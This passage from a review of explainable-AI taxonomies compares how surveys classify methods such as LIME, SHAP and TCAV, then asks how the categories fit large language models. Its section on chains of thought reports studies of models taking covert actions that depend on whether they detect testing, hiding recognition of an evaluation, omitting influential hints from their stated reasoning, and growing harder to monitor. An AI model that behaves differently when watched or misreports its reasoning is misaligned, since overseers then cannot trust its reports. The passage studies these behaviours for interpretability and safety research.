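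| Visual | A heatmap over a picture | Probably the most natural way to communicate |
| Mixed | A caption with a highlighted picture | Tries to offset the weaknesses of single formats |

The format of an explanation can differ from the form of the model it explains. Vilone and Longo's example is Feature Tweaking, which explains random forests. These models consist of many decision trees, and so of rules, but the method returns a number, the size of the change that would move an input into another class. Vilone and Longo made output format a separate dimension, so that a method could be classed as both visual and local. Their claim that no published survey had considered this dimension is a little too strong, because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues already had categories for textual and visual explanations.

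Taxonomies become harder to use as they gain dimensions. The core distinctions give six classes, because a method is inherent, post-hoc and agnostic, or post-hoc and specific, and each of these can be local or global. Sokol and Flach, another of Speith's eleven papers, propose more than 30 dimensions. If each had only two values and all were independent, there would be over a billion combinations. Speith notes that they meant to offer a list of attributes rather than a taxonomy, but the list is still too long to serve as an overview. Speith recommends the conceptual approach, which has fewer dimensions, to people who want a solid picture of the field and to teams from several disciplines. However, the core dimensions are technical, and a psychologist on such a team may care more about whether an explanation suits the way people reason.

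A mixed taxonomy combines all of these. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues first separate inherently interpretable models from post-hoc methods, then divide the post-hoc methods into agnostic and specific ones. They place four main categories at the bottom of the tree: explanation by simplification (which mostly means surrogate models), feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Minh and colleagues, Angelov and colleagues, and Belle and Papantonis use much the same tree.

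Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they combine the most important distinctions and the papers presenting them cover many methods. But Speith also warns that the bottom level of these taxonomies is "highly misleading", because its categories overlap while the diagrams make them look separate. The warning is hard to reconcile with the recommendation, since newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the overlap. The recommendation makes more sense for the papers' lists of methods than for their diagrams.

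Speith's four approaches also have uneven support. Of the eleven papers, five are conceptual, four are mixed, one is functioning-based and one is result-based. Speith had to borrow categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues to fill out the functioning-based approach. The functioning-based and result-based approaches are better understood as useful questions to ask about a method than as established traditions.

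### A synthesis of more than fifty surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel searched Google Scholar for surveys published from 2010 to early 2021, scanned the titles of the first 300 results of each search, and followed references from the papers they kept. They discuss more than 50 surveys in detail. From these they collected every property that authors had used to describe explanation methods, merged the synonyms, and arranged the properties to follow the steps of building an explanation system. They published the preprint in 2021 and the journal version in 2023.

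Their scheme has three main branches. The first, the problem definition, covers what is to be explained. The second is the explanator, their word for the component that produces the explanation. The third contains the metrics for judging it.

| Main branch | Sub-branches | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Task | Type of task, such as classification or object detection; type of input data |
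| | Model interpretability | Whether people can understand the model directly, and if not, where the explanation comes from |
| Explanator | Input | What the method needs; whether it needs access to the model's internals; local or global |
| | Output | What aspect of the system it explains; the type of information; the presentation |
| | Interactivity | Whether users can explore or correct the explanation |
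| | Mathematical constraints | Properties such as linearity, or a limit on the number of queries to the model |
| Metrics | Functionally grounded | Measures that need no people |
| | Human-grounded | Measures that need people, often on a simplified task |
| | Application-grounded | Measures taken in the real application |

A detailed taxonomy can show cases that a two-way distinction hides. Schwalbe and Finzel place two options between inherently interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. A blended model combines a readable part with an opaque one, and a self-explaining model returns an explanation along with its output. ProtoPNet, for example, classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photo with patches from training pictures, and can show that the bird's beak resembles those of sparrows in the training pictures. People can follow the comparison, but the network that measures the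 resemblance is still a black box.

They also include a category between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. DeepRED, for example, works backwards through a neural network and extracts a decision tree between each pair of layers. It needs the values that the layers pass on, as well as the network's inputs and outputs, but not the full architecture.

It is also useful to sort methods by the aspect of a system they explain. Most of the methods in the introduction explain how a model processes an input. TCAV, the concept-based method, explains the network's inner representation. Other methods examine how a model changes during training, how uncertain its predictions are, or what the data look like before any model exists. Two explanations can therefore both be correct but have little to do with each other.

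Schwalbe and Finzel also separate the type of information in an explanation from how it is presented. The loan applicant's scores, −0.30 for income and −0.20 for debt, are feature importance whether the bank prints them as numbers, draws them as bars or describes them in a sentence. Mixed taxonomies lose this distinction when they list feature relevance and visual explanation side by side.

The branch for metrics fits the taxonomy less well because a method's faithfulness, unlike its being post-hoc, depends on the model and often on the input. LIME's surrogate, for example, came within 0.01 of the bank's true output for one applicant but could do much worse elsewhere. At the end of the preprint, Schwalbe and Finzel classify more than 50 methods by seven criteria, none of which is a metric. The metrics do not sort the methods, but they are a helpful checklist for someone planning a test.

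Schwalbe and Finzel call their taxonomy complete with respect to the literature they searched. In their conclusion they concede, more accurately, that the survey is incomplete and will remain so, because their search terms and research trends at the time influenced what they found. Still, their collection is broad enough to reveal distinctions between categories that smaller taxonomies had merged.

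### The same method under different headings

Speith compared how several of the taxonomies classify well-known methods. Two of these methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, score each input feature of a neural network by comparing the actual input with a reference input, such as a black image. The table shows part of the comparison, with a dash where Speith gives no classification.

| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
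|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance, by perturbation | Surrogate |
| Integrated Gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by gradients | Local perturbation |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | Use of the model's structure |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
| Counterfactuals | – | Local explanation | Example | – |
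| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance, by perturbation | – |

SHAP shows that the taxonomies can agree. The three labels mean the same thing, apart from the extra detail that McDermid and colleagues supply.

LIME's labels conflict less than they seem to. "Surrogate" and "simplification" mean the same thing, and "feature importance" is compatible with both. The formula that LIME returned for the loan applicant is a surrogate model, and its two coefficients are feature scores. Schwalbe and Finzel call LIME a "corner case" for this reason. Their remark is fair, but it is awkward for a taxonomy because LIME is among the most cited methods in the field.

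McDermid and colleagues put Integrated Gradients in the category where Samek and Müller put DeepLIFT, and vice versa. Speith reports the swap without explaining it, but a possible reason is that both methods perturb the input and exploit the model's structure, while the taxonomies allow each method only one of these categories. Integrated Gradients moves from the reference input to the actual input in small steps, which can be seen as perturbation, and averages the gradients along the way, which can be seen as exploiting the model's structure. DeepLIFT compares the activations for the two inputs and passes the differences back through the network, so it also involves both a changed input and the model's structure.

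TCAV's labels describe different aspects of it. Angelov and colleagues call it a concept model, which refers to the human concept, such as "striped". The label "meta-explanation" also makes sense, because the TCAV score combines individual results from many photos.

### Where the disagreements come from

Part of the problem is that authors draw overlapping categories as if a method could belong to only one. Mixed taxonomies suffer most from this. "Local" describes how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, "visual" describes its presentation, and "simplification" and "feature relevance" describe its content. LIME applied to a photograph fits all four. Some papers acknowledge the overlap in remarks that a reader relying on the diagrams will miss. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state that LIME falls under both simplification and local explanation, and Speith credits Minh and colleagues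 with admitting that some methods belong in several categories.

Drawing the categories this way also leads to false statements. The diagrams in Angelov et al. and in Belle and Papantonis show visual and local explanations only under model-agnostic methods. But a saliency map is visual, local because it concerns one picture, and model-specific because it requires the network's gradients. Speith calls the exclusion of model-specific methods from these categories unfounded.

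Terminology adds to the confusion, and ambiguous terms cause more of it than synonyms do. Most readers will guess that "feature relevance" and "feature importance" are the same, but "simplification" could also mean altering the original model, which is a different category. Many authors call a model "transparent" if people can understand it, but a neural network with published weights is also transparent in the ordinary sense, even though nobody can follow it.

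Taxonomies also use the same word for different things. Most use "scope" for the difference between local and global explanations, but Schwalbe and Finzel note that it can also refer to the part of the system that a method explains. They use "type" for the kind of information in an explanation, while *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue images, uses it for the difference between model-agnostic and model-specific methods.

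Taxonomies use the word "intrinsic" in substantively different senses. The pathology review calls a method intrinsic if the explanation is part of the model's own computation, and gives attention weights as an example. These are numbers inside some neural networks that control how strongly each part of the input affects the processing of other parts. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) also lists the attention weights of transformers as intrinsic, next to linear models and decision trees. But a person can read a short decision tree and predict its output, and nobody can do that with a large transformer, even when its attention weights are clearly displayed. Readers who take "intrinsic" to mean "understandable" will expect to understand such a model better than they can.

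Some disagreements are probably mistakes. Vilone and Longo list SHAP as global, while Schwalbe and Finzel list it as local. Local is right, because SHAP as Lundberg and Lee defined it explains one output at a time. The label "global" might come from the common practice of averaging SHAP scores over many inputs to rank features for the whole model. However, Vilone and Longo list TreeExplainer, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, as local. Schwalbe and Finzel's preprint has a similar slip. Its text describes partial dependence plots, which show a feature's average effect over a dataset, as global and a variant for single cases as local, but its summary table reverses the two labels.

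*A System's Approach Taxonomy for User-Centred XAI* (2023) merges two dimensions by giving "model-specific" as another name for local explanations. This is an error, because LIME explains one output but works on any model.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences of purpose. Samek and Müller wrote for researchers who work on neural networks for images and care whether a method uses gradients. A hospital that wants to show doctors a heatmap needs to know this only when it installs the software. Speith considers such differences natural in the details but is surprised that they extend to the main categories.

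### Speith's three remedies

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy, a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. The combined taxonomy takes the conceptual approach and adds functioning, result and output format as further dimensions. It allows more than one answer where a method needs it. LIME then looks like this:

| Dimension | LIME |
|---|---|
| Stage | Post-hoc |
| Applicability | Model-agnostic |
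| Scope | Local |
| Functioning | Perturbation |
| Result | Surrogate model and feature relevance |
| Output format | Mixed |
| Type of problem | Classification or regression |
| Input data | Tables, text or images |

The conflict over LIME disappears because "surrogate" and "feature importance" are now two entries in one row and "local" is in another. Integrated Gradients could likewise be listed under functioning as both perturbation and use of structure. This improvement requires only a few more dimensions than the core three.

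Counterfactual explanations remain hard to classify. Speith puts them under feature relevance, together with TCAV, and proposes subcategories to separate the two. But a counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan with an income of £30,000" describes an altered applicant whom the model would have accepted. This is closer to an example than to a measure of feature relevance, since it gives no score for income. Schwalbe and Finzel give contrastive and counterfactual explanations their own type, which seems the better solution.

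The combined taxonomy also cannot distinguish methods by the quality of their answers. LIME and SHAP would have nearly the same entries, yet LIME gave the applicant's low income a score of −0.35 and SHAP gave it −0.30. Speith considers adding fidelity (faithfulness) as a dimension, and expects model-specific methods to do better on it because they use the model's internals. That is plausible as a tendency, but Lamsiyah and colleagues' review of sparse autoencoders showed that access to the internals does not guarantee fidelity. Like Schwalbe and Finzel's metrics, fidelity must be measured on each model, so a fixed entry in a table could mislead.

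The database would hold as many methods as possible, classified along the taxonomy's dimensions, and users could search and sort it. A psychologist might start with output format and a developer with applicability. Sokol and Flach had already proposed fact sheets that describe single methods along their 30-odd dimensions, and Schwalbe and Finzel's table of more than 50 methods is a small, static version of such a database. Speith does not discuss who would maintain the database, which is a serious omission because researchers publish new methods every week. Its editors would also have to settle every dispute like those described above, and a wrong entry for SHAP would reach more people in a popular database than it does in one survey.

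The decision tree would lead a user to a suitable method through a series of questions. Speith's first question is whether the system already exists or is still to be designed, which corresponds to the choice between post-hoc and inherent methods. Later questions would concern how a method works or what it produces. Speith suggests separate trees for readers from outside computer science and for different areas, since some post-hoc methods may be unacceptable where lives are at stake.

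In the loan example, suppose the bank bought its model from a company that keeps the internals secret. The explanation must be post-hoc because the model already exists, and model-agnostic because its internals are hidden. A rejected applicant wants to know about one decision, so the explanation must be local, and wants to know what to change, which points to a counterfactual. Answering these four questions narrows the field to one family of methods, but the bank still has to choose how to measure distance between applicants. That choice determines whether the closest counterfactual is more income or less debt.

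Speith took the idea from Arya and colleagues, who had built a taxonomy around questions developers might ask themselves. According to Schwalbe and Finzel, that taxonomy also underlies IBM's AI Explainability 360, a software package with eight methods, so at least one decision tree was in working software before Speith's review. A tree attached to a package can only lead users to methods in that package, but they can run those methods immediately.

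### Deriving a taxonomy from mathematics

Some researchers think the verbal definitions are the problem. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, argue that existing taxonomies reflect their authors' preferences and so cannot support general conclusions. They propose deriving the distinctions from category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems through objects and the arrows between them. An arrow can represent a process that turns one object into another, and arrows can be joined to represent a sequence of processes.

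Their starting point is a learning system with two arrows:

η : X × P → Y × E

∇ : Y* × Y × P → P

The arrow η is the model. It takes an input from X and parameters from P, and returns an output in Y and an explanation in E. For an ordinary black box, E has only one possible value, so the explanation carries no information. The arrow ∇ is the training procedure. It takes the model's output, the current parameters and the correct answer from Y*, and returns new parameters.

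The familiar distinctions then depend on what an explainer receives. A model-agnostic explainer receives the model's inputs and outputs (Y × X), and a model-specific explainer also receives the model's parameters (Y × X × P). An intrinsic explainer is itself the model, so it returns the output and the explanation together.

The notation captures the difference between agnostic and specific methods exactly. It implies that an agnostic explainer cannot distinguish between the two banks in the introduction, because their inputs and outputs are identical.

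Barbiero and colleagues are less convincing when they define post-hoc and model-specific explainers identically, as explainers that receive Y × X × P. Read literally, this makes every post-hoc method model-specific, yet they give surrogate models as examples of both post-hoc and model-agnostic methods. Letting an explainer ignore the parameters P could repair the definition, but the formula would then no longer distinguish the two categories.

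They also distinguish forward methods, which use the model's parameters, from backward methods, which use a gradient. Their formula for backward methods contains the gradient of the training error with respect to the parameters. But one of their examples, the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. In their main text, they do not formally define the distinction between local and global, one of the three that nearly everyone uses.

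Barbiero and colleagues draw a distinction that most taxonomies lack. A syntactic explanation is a sentence in a formal language, such as "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". A semantic explanation gives the symbols a concrete interpretation, as a heatmap does when it assigns a degree of relevance to each pixel. They use this distinction to compare saliency maps with LIME's feature scores. Both amount to a list of statements that a certain item is relevant, so if there are as many features as pixels, one can convert either into the other. A user study comparing a heatmap with a bar chart of the same scores therefore tests the two displays and provides little evidence about the explanations behind them.

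The argument supports Schwalbe and Finzel's separation of information from presentation, which they reached by sorting words from surveys. However, researchers still disagree about the labels despite the mathematics. Barbiero and colleagues cite SHAP as a surrogate model, but the taxonomies in Speith's comparison list SHAP, and even LIME, under feature importance. A formal definition can specify what information an explainer receives, but people still have to decide which features of a method matter enough to name a category after.

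### What later authors took up

Later work has kept the core dimensions but mostly not adopted the larger proposals. The pathology review sorts methods by stage, type and scope, which correspond to Speith's stage, applicability and scope, and defines them in ordinary language. The survey of human-centred evaluation cites Speith as evidence that many taxonomies exist and presents its own, which it calls conceptual. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites Speith on misleading terminology and also presents a new taxonomy, a graph that readers navigate according to their research needs. The graph loosely resembles Speith's decision tree, but its main division is between explanations that use examples and explanations that use features.

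*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* is a better test of demand for taxonomies, because the reviewers wanted one to use rather than to publish. They first noted each study's method without categories, then looked for an up-to-date scheme that fit their notes. They chose one by Ali and colleagues, which divides methods into those that explain the data, those that explain through the model and those that work post hoc. This suggests they found a ready-made scheme with a few broad headings more useful than a fuller set of dimensions, though one review is weak evidence.

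The history of the database and the broader decision trees is harder to trace, since such tools may exist as websites or inside companies without anyone citing Speith. The later surveys do show that authors kept producing new taxonomies after Speith's review, and two of these surveys cite the review and add taxonomies of their own.

### Should there be only one taxonomy?

Speith proposes a combined taxonomy but thinks the methods are too varied for a single scheme to cover them all and still be practical. Every taxonomy therefore has to leave something out, and the right omissions depend on the reader. Speith compares this to explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that one phenomenon can have several legitimate explanations. A philosopher might sort methods by the kind of explanation they give, such as whether it shows why one outcome occurred instead of another, and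 ignore whether they use gradients. Langer and colleagues, whose paper is among the eleven, connect the technical dimensions to people's interests. Someone rejected by a model will probably want a local explanation, whereas a regulator looking for widespread discrimination needs a global one.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a recent review, found that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. The core dimensions therefore put most of the methods in the same category and give a pathologist little help in choosing between them. To separate the methods, the review adds a second taxonomy that groups them by methodological family.

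*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews 105 studies on systems that change their own behaviour while they run. Every post-hoc method in the review used LIME, SHAP or both, and every intrinsic method was a kind of decision tree. The usual distinction between post-hoc and intrinsic methods therefore covered only a few techniques, and it had no good place for the methods that the authors considered most promising. Some of these keep a log of the system's actions and filter it to reconstruct what happened. Others use a separate model built to explain the system, or reason about causes with symbols. The authors made a class for "more innovative" approaches, which suits their purpose of pointing to future research, but the name will become outdated.

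The objection from Barbiero and colleagues partly applies to this pluralism. If every group of authors sorts methods in its own way, results from different fields become hard to compare, and a newcomer has to read several taxonomies to understand one. Shared core dimensions solve much of this problem if authors use them in the same sense. The pathology review describes its three axes as independent, so that a method's place on one never fixes its place on another. But Schwalbe and Finzel, like Vilone and Longo, point out that inherently interpretable models are always model-specific, so the axes are not fully independent. The pathologists could correct this and still keep their own families of methods. The labelling of SHAP as global and the claim that local methods are model-specific could be corrected in the same way, since both are wrong whatever the taxonomy is for.

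## Do the existing categories fit large language models?

Most of the methods described so far assume a model that returns one number or one label, such as the 0.20 for the loan applicant. A large language model produces text instead, one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, usually with some randomness. The probability of a whole answer y, given a prompt x, is therefore a product with one factor per token:

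P(y | x) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the bank replaced its decision tree with a language model that reads a 3,000-token application and writes a 150-token letter, a full feature attribution would contain 450,000 scores for the application's influence on the letter. It would need another 11,175 for the influence of earlier tokens in the letter on later ones. Many of these scores would be correct but useless. In "we regret that we must refuse your application", the word "refuse" is almost inevitable after "regret", so "regret" would get a high score, but the applicant wants to know what led to "regret".

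Text inputs are also difficult for Shapley values, which require treating parts of the input as unknown. One can treat an income as unknown by averaging over other applicants' incomes, but the word "not" has no such average, and deleting it reverses the meaning of the sentence. An exact calculation also has to consider every possible group of tokens, and for 3,000 tokens the number of groups has 904 digits. Researchers reduce the problem by treating whole sentences as features and by explaining a single contrast, such as the probability of "refuse" against that of "approve" where the letter announces the decision. Such a contrast works when one word states the decision, but a summary or a computer program has no such word.

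Users can also ask a language model why it refused a loan, which they cannot do with a decision tree. The answer takes one query and anyone can read it, but it may not be true.

### Which of the core distinctions survive?

The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods fits large language models best, although it now mostly reflects who has access to a model's internals. Customers of a commercial model see only its inputs and outputs, while the company's staff can inspect its activations. Outside researchers therefore study models with published weights. testingthewaters (2026) complains in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that these researchers cannot tell whether their techniques would work on models whose architecture is secret.

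The distinction between local and global explanations needs intermediate levels, because an explanation can now concern one token, one answer, one kind of task or the whole model. Much mechanistic research falls between local and global. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a study in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". The concept "rabbit" was active inside the model before it began the line, and when the researchers removed that concept or inserted another, such as "green", the line changed. This explains one couplet and suggests how Claude writes others, but it isn't a global explanation. In their taxonomy of mechanistic methods, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka avoid this distinction by using "scope", a term that already has several meanings, for the part of the network under study, such as a neuron, a layer or a circuit.

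The distinction between inherent and post-hoc still describes how people use a technique, but it no longer classifies the techniques themselves. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components are part of the model's computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A probe, which is a small classifier that detects a concept in a model's activations, is post-hoc because the model runs just as well without it. So is a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model. But CoCoMix, one of the systems in the survey, uses a sparse autoencoder during pretraining and feeds the predicted concepts back into the model's computation, which makes the same tool intrinsic.

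The test has a weakness, since changing the neurons of an ordinary black box also changes its output. The definition therefore depends mostly on the word "interpretable", and Gao and colleagues concede that the field has no accepted way to measure interpretability.

### Taxonomies made for language models

In a 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves divide interpretability methods into four groups. Behavioural methods vary the input, for example by changing the name on a loan application, and record the output. Attributional methods trace an output back to parts of the input. The introduction describes the other two groups, concept-based methods such as TCAV and mechanistic methods such as the search for circuits.

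This scheme is easy to remember and roughly indicates what evidence a method provides. The last two groups overlap, because a sparse autoencoder finds concepts but researchers mostly use it as a step towards finding circuits. All four groups also mainly concern models that are already trained.

Gao and colleagues cover the other half of the field, language models designed to be interpretable, and sort them by five design principles.

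| Principle | What the designer does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Builds the model from operations whose place and mathematical meaning people can inspect | Additive model | Can express less; slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Makes internal variables correspond to concepts people understand | Concept bottleneck model | Needs extra supervision; may lose information |
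| Representational decomposability | Splits the internal space into independent parts that people can change separately | Backpack language model | Hard to enforce without losing flexibility |
| Explicit modularisation | Divides the model into modules, with a router that selects some of them for each input | Mixture of experts | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity induction | Trains an otherwise standard network to use few connections or units at a time | Weight-sparse transformer | Inefficient on current hardware; hard to scale |

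The loan example shows what functional transparency can cost. A generalised additive model adds up one curve per feature:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(income) + f₂(debt)

The two curves are easy to plot, but no choice of curves reproduces the bank's tree, in which a low income and a high debt lower the output from 0.80 to 0.20 only when they occur together. An extended version of the model adds a term for each pair of features, and it matches the tree exactly with a term of −0.60 for applicants who have both a low income and a high debt. A text with thousands of tokens has millions of pairs, so designers of language models use other approaches. B-cos networks, for example, weaken a unit's response when its input and weights point in different directions, so a unit responds strongly only when the two are aligned.

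A concept bottleneck model first converts its input into named concepts and then predicts from those concepts alone. The bank's version would read the application, output "low income: yes, high debt: yes", and decide from those two answers. It would discard everything else in the application, including facts that would have improved the decision. Hybrid versions therefore add a side channel of unlabelled information. CB-LLM, a language model of this kind, uses extra training to keep the named concepts out of the side channel. The applicant then knows which named concepts counted, but cannot rule out that the side channel carried other information, such as race.

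In a Backpack language model, each word has several fixed vectors, roughly one per sense, and the prediction comes from a weighted sum of these vectors. A person can find the vector for the financial sense of "bank" and edit it to change how the model uses the word. But another neural network sets the weights, and the reasons for a particular weight remain opaque.

The last two principles are so broad that they include ordinary models. A mixture of experts has a clear path from router to module, but developers usually train the router to spread the work evenly, and the resulting modules may not correspond to anything people would recognise. Gao and colleagues know this and concentrate on variants with more meaningful modules. But they also list gated units, which multiply one signal by another that can suppress it, under latent sparsity. Many standard language models contain such units, and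 few people would call those models interpretable. Gao and colleagues say in the survey's section on open problems that sparsity does not guarantee clear meaning.

Most of the designs have so far worked only at small or moderate scale. Rudin's argument from the introduction, that people should replace black boxes with readable models, is therefore of little use yet to someone choosing a language model for a bank. A partial exception is the weight-sparse transformer, which researchers at OpenAI trained with most of its connections set to zero. They also trained a sparse and a dense model together and linked them, so that features found in the readable sparse model could help explain the dense one.

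### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is hard to place in the existing taxonomies. In the four-way scheme it is behavioural evidence, because it is part of the output. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, likewise counts reading a model's written reasoning as a black-box method. It fits none of Gao and colleagues' five principles. Models that produce a chain of thought fit the form of Schwalbe and Finzel's self-explaining models, which return an explanation along with the output, but calling them self-explaining assumes that the text explains something.

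An explanation that a model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer, but a chain of thought comes first, and the model reads it while producing the rest. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested this influence in a study summarised in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from their reasoning, and fewer when the researchers added such remarks. The written reasoning therefore affected behaviour and seems intrinsic by Gao and colleagues' causal test, although it can still leave out the factor that mattered most.

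The usual training does not prevent such omissions. A model learns to write explanations from texts in which people explain themselves, and later from rewards for good answers. Neither step compares the written reasons with the computation inside the network. For example, according to Inc. Russia, Anthropic's researchers found that Claude does arithmetic by working out an approximate and an exact result in parallel, but describes a different method when asked. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, that description may be a good justification of the sum without being a rationale.

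In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should have said so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The design is convincing because the researchers knew what caused the switch. The results are weaker evidence about problems that a model cannot solve without writing down intermediate steps, where more of the reasoning has to appear in the text.

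In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) look for unspoken thoughts directly by translating a model's activations into English. They train two copies of the model. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text, and the second, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards both for making ĥ close to h. If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

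Anthropic applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It refused to blackmail the engineer and gave ethical reasons. It never wrote that the situation might be a test, but the translated activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The Decoder reports that the translations showed recognition of a test more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in most of the evaluations the model's own text almost never mentioned it.

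These numbers show that the written reasoning was incomplete, but not that the ethical reasons were false. A model could suspect a test and still refuse for the reasons it gave. The translations are also fallible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithfulness or readability, and a verbaliser could add plausible details that don't hurt the reconstruction. They therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, which makes the findings more credible than the translations alone would.

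The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's list of problems its interpretability team wants to find now includes cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what it is doing.

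### How mechanistic interpretability relates to XAI

Mechanistic interpretability is formally a branch of XAI, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka classify as post-hoc and model-specific, but in practice it developed separately. Its early researchers worked on image models and published mostly on blogs and forums such as LessWrong. When they turned to language models, academics in natural language processing had already been studying the internals of such models for years. Some of these academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering known methods under new names. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding.

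Some terms also mean different things in the older XAI literature and the mechanistic literature. In the loan example, a feature is a fact about the applicant, such as income. In mechanistic work, it is a property that the network represents internally, usually as a direction in its activations, so "feature attribution" can mean two different things. The aims differ too. A rejected applicant wants to know what to change, and a diagram of a circuit would not help. Mechanistic researchers compare their work to recovering the source code of a compiled program, and many hope to find dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka say that the mechanistic and language processing communities share the goal of AI safety. That seems to overstate the field's unity, because many language researchers only wanted to know what models had learned about grammar.

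The meaning of "mechanistic" itself became a matter of dispute. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, in a 2024 paper on its history, distinguished four uses:

- research that explains a network through its causal mechanisms;
- any research on a network's internals;
- work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
- interpretability research in general, especially on language models.

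The first two senses describe methods and the last two describe people. The choice of sense matters for probing, which is mechanistic in the second sense but not in the first, because a probe can detect that a model's activations contain the information "high debt" even if the model never uses it. Probing also predates the mechanistic community, although Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that authors now often count it among that community's methods. A reader who sees "mechanistic" in a title should check whether the researchers intervened on the model or only observed it, which is one of the three criteria in Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's own taxonomy.

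The separation is only partial. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on mechanistic interpretability whose headings cover circuits and sparse autoencoders but not LIME or SHAP. However, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, borrow from the older field. Their J++ lens reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers, using averaged derivatives that show how activations in one layer affect those in later layers. Some of these derivatives are very noisy. To reduce the noise, the lens discards groups of activations that give poor results and uses layerwise relevance propagation, which XAI researchers introduced in 2015 to make heatmaps of images.

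### Benchmarks for mechanistic methods

Mechanistic researchers need common tests because an explanation can look convincing when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately left out a correction for testing thousands of regions at once. Méloux and colleagues collect similar cases from AI. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing.

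The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, has two parts. In the first, a method must find the circuit responsible for a task and is scored on how well the model performs when only that circuit works normally. In the second, a method must find where the model stores an intermediate value, such as a digit to be carried in addition. The test is to insert the value from another sum there and check whether the answer changes as it should.

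For circuits, the best results came from methods that estimate the importance of every connection and methods that learn which connections to switch off. For intermediate values, a method trained on examples of the value in question did best. The features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons. On AxBench, another benchmark from 2025, asking a model in the prompt to write about a given concept worked better than any method that edited the model's internals, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive.

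These results contributed to a loss of confidence in sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text. Both benchmarks used models that are small by current standards and tested only concepts or values named in advance, so they are better for showing that a method fails at a basic task than for predicting that it will succeed at a hard one.

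In November 2026 the company Goodfire argued that the field had abandoned single neurons too early. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. One of their tests used descriptions of neurons to predict how the neurons would respond. They also compared neurons with random directions, the kind of control that the dead salmon example shows is needed. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

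In a companion essay, Nick Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Another 7% have two, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the result important but warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, because the two figures measure different things. Even a correct label for every neuron would not explain how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer.

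### From complete explanation to usable tools

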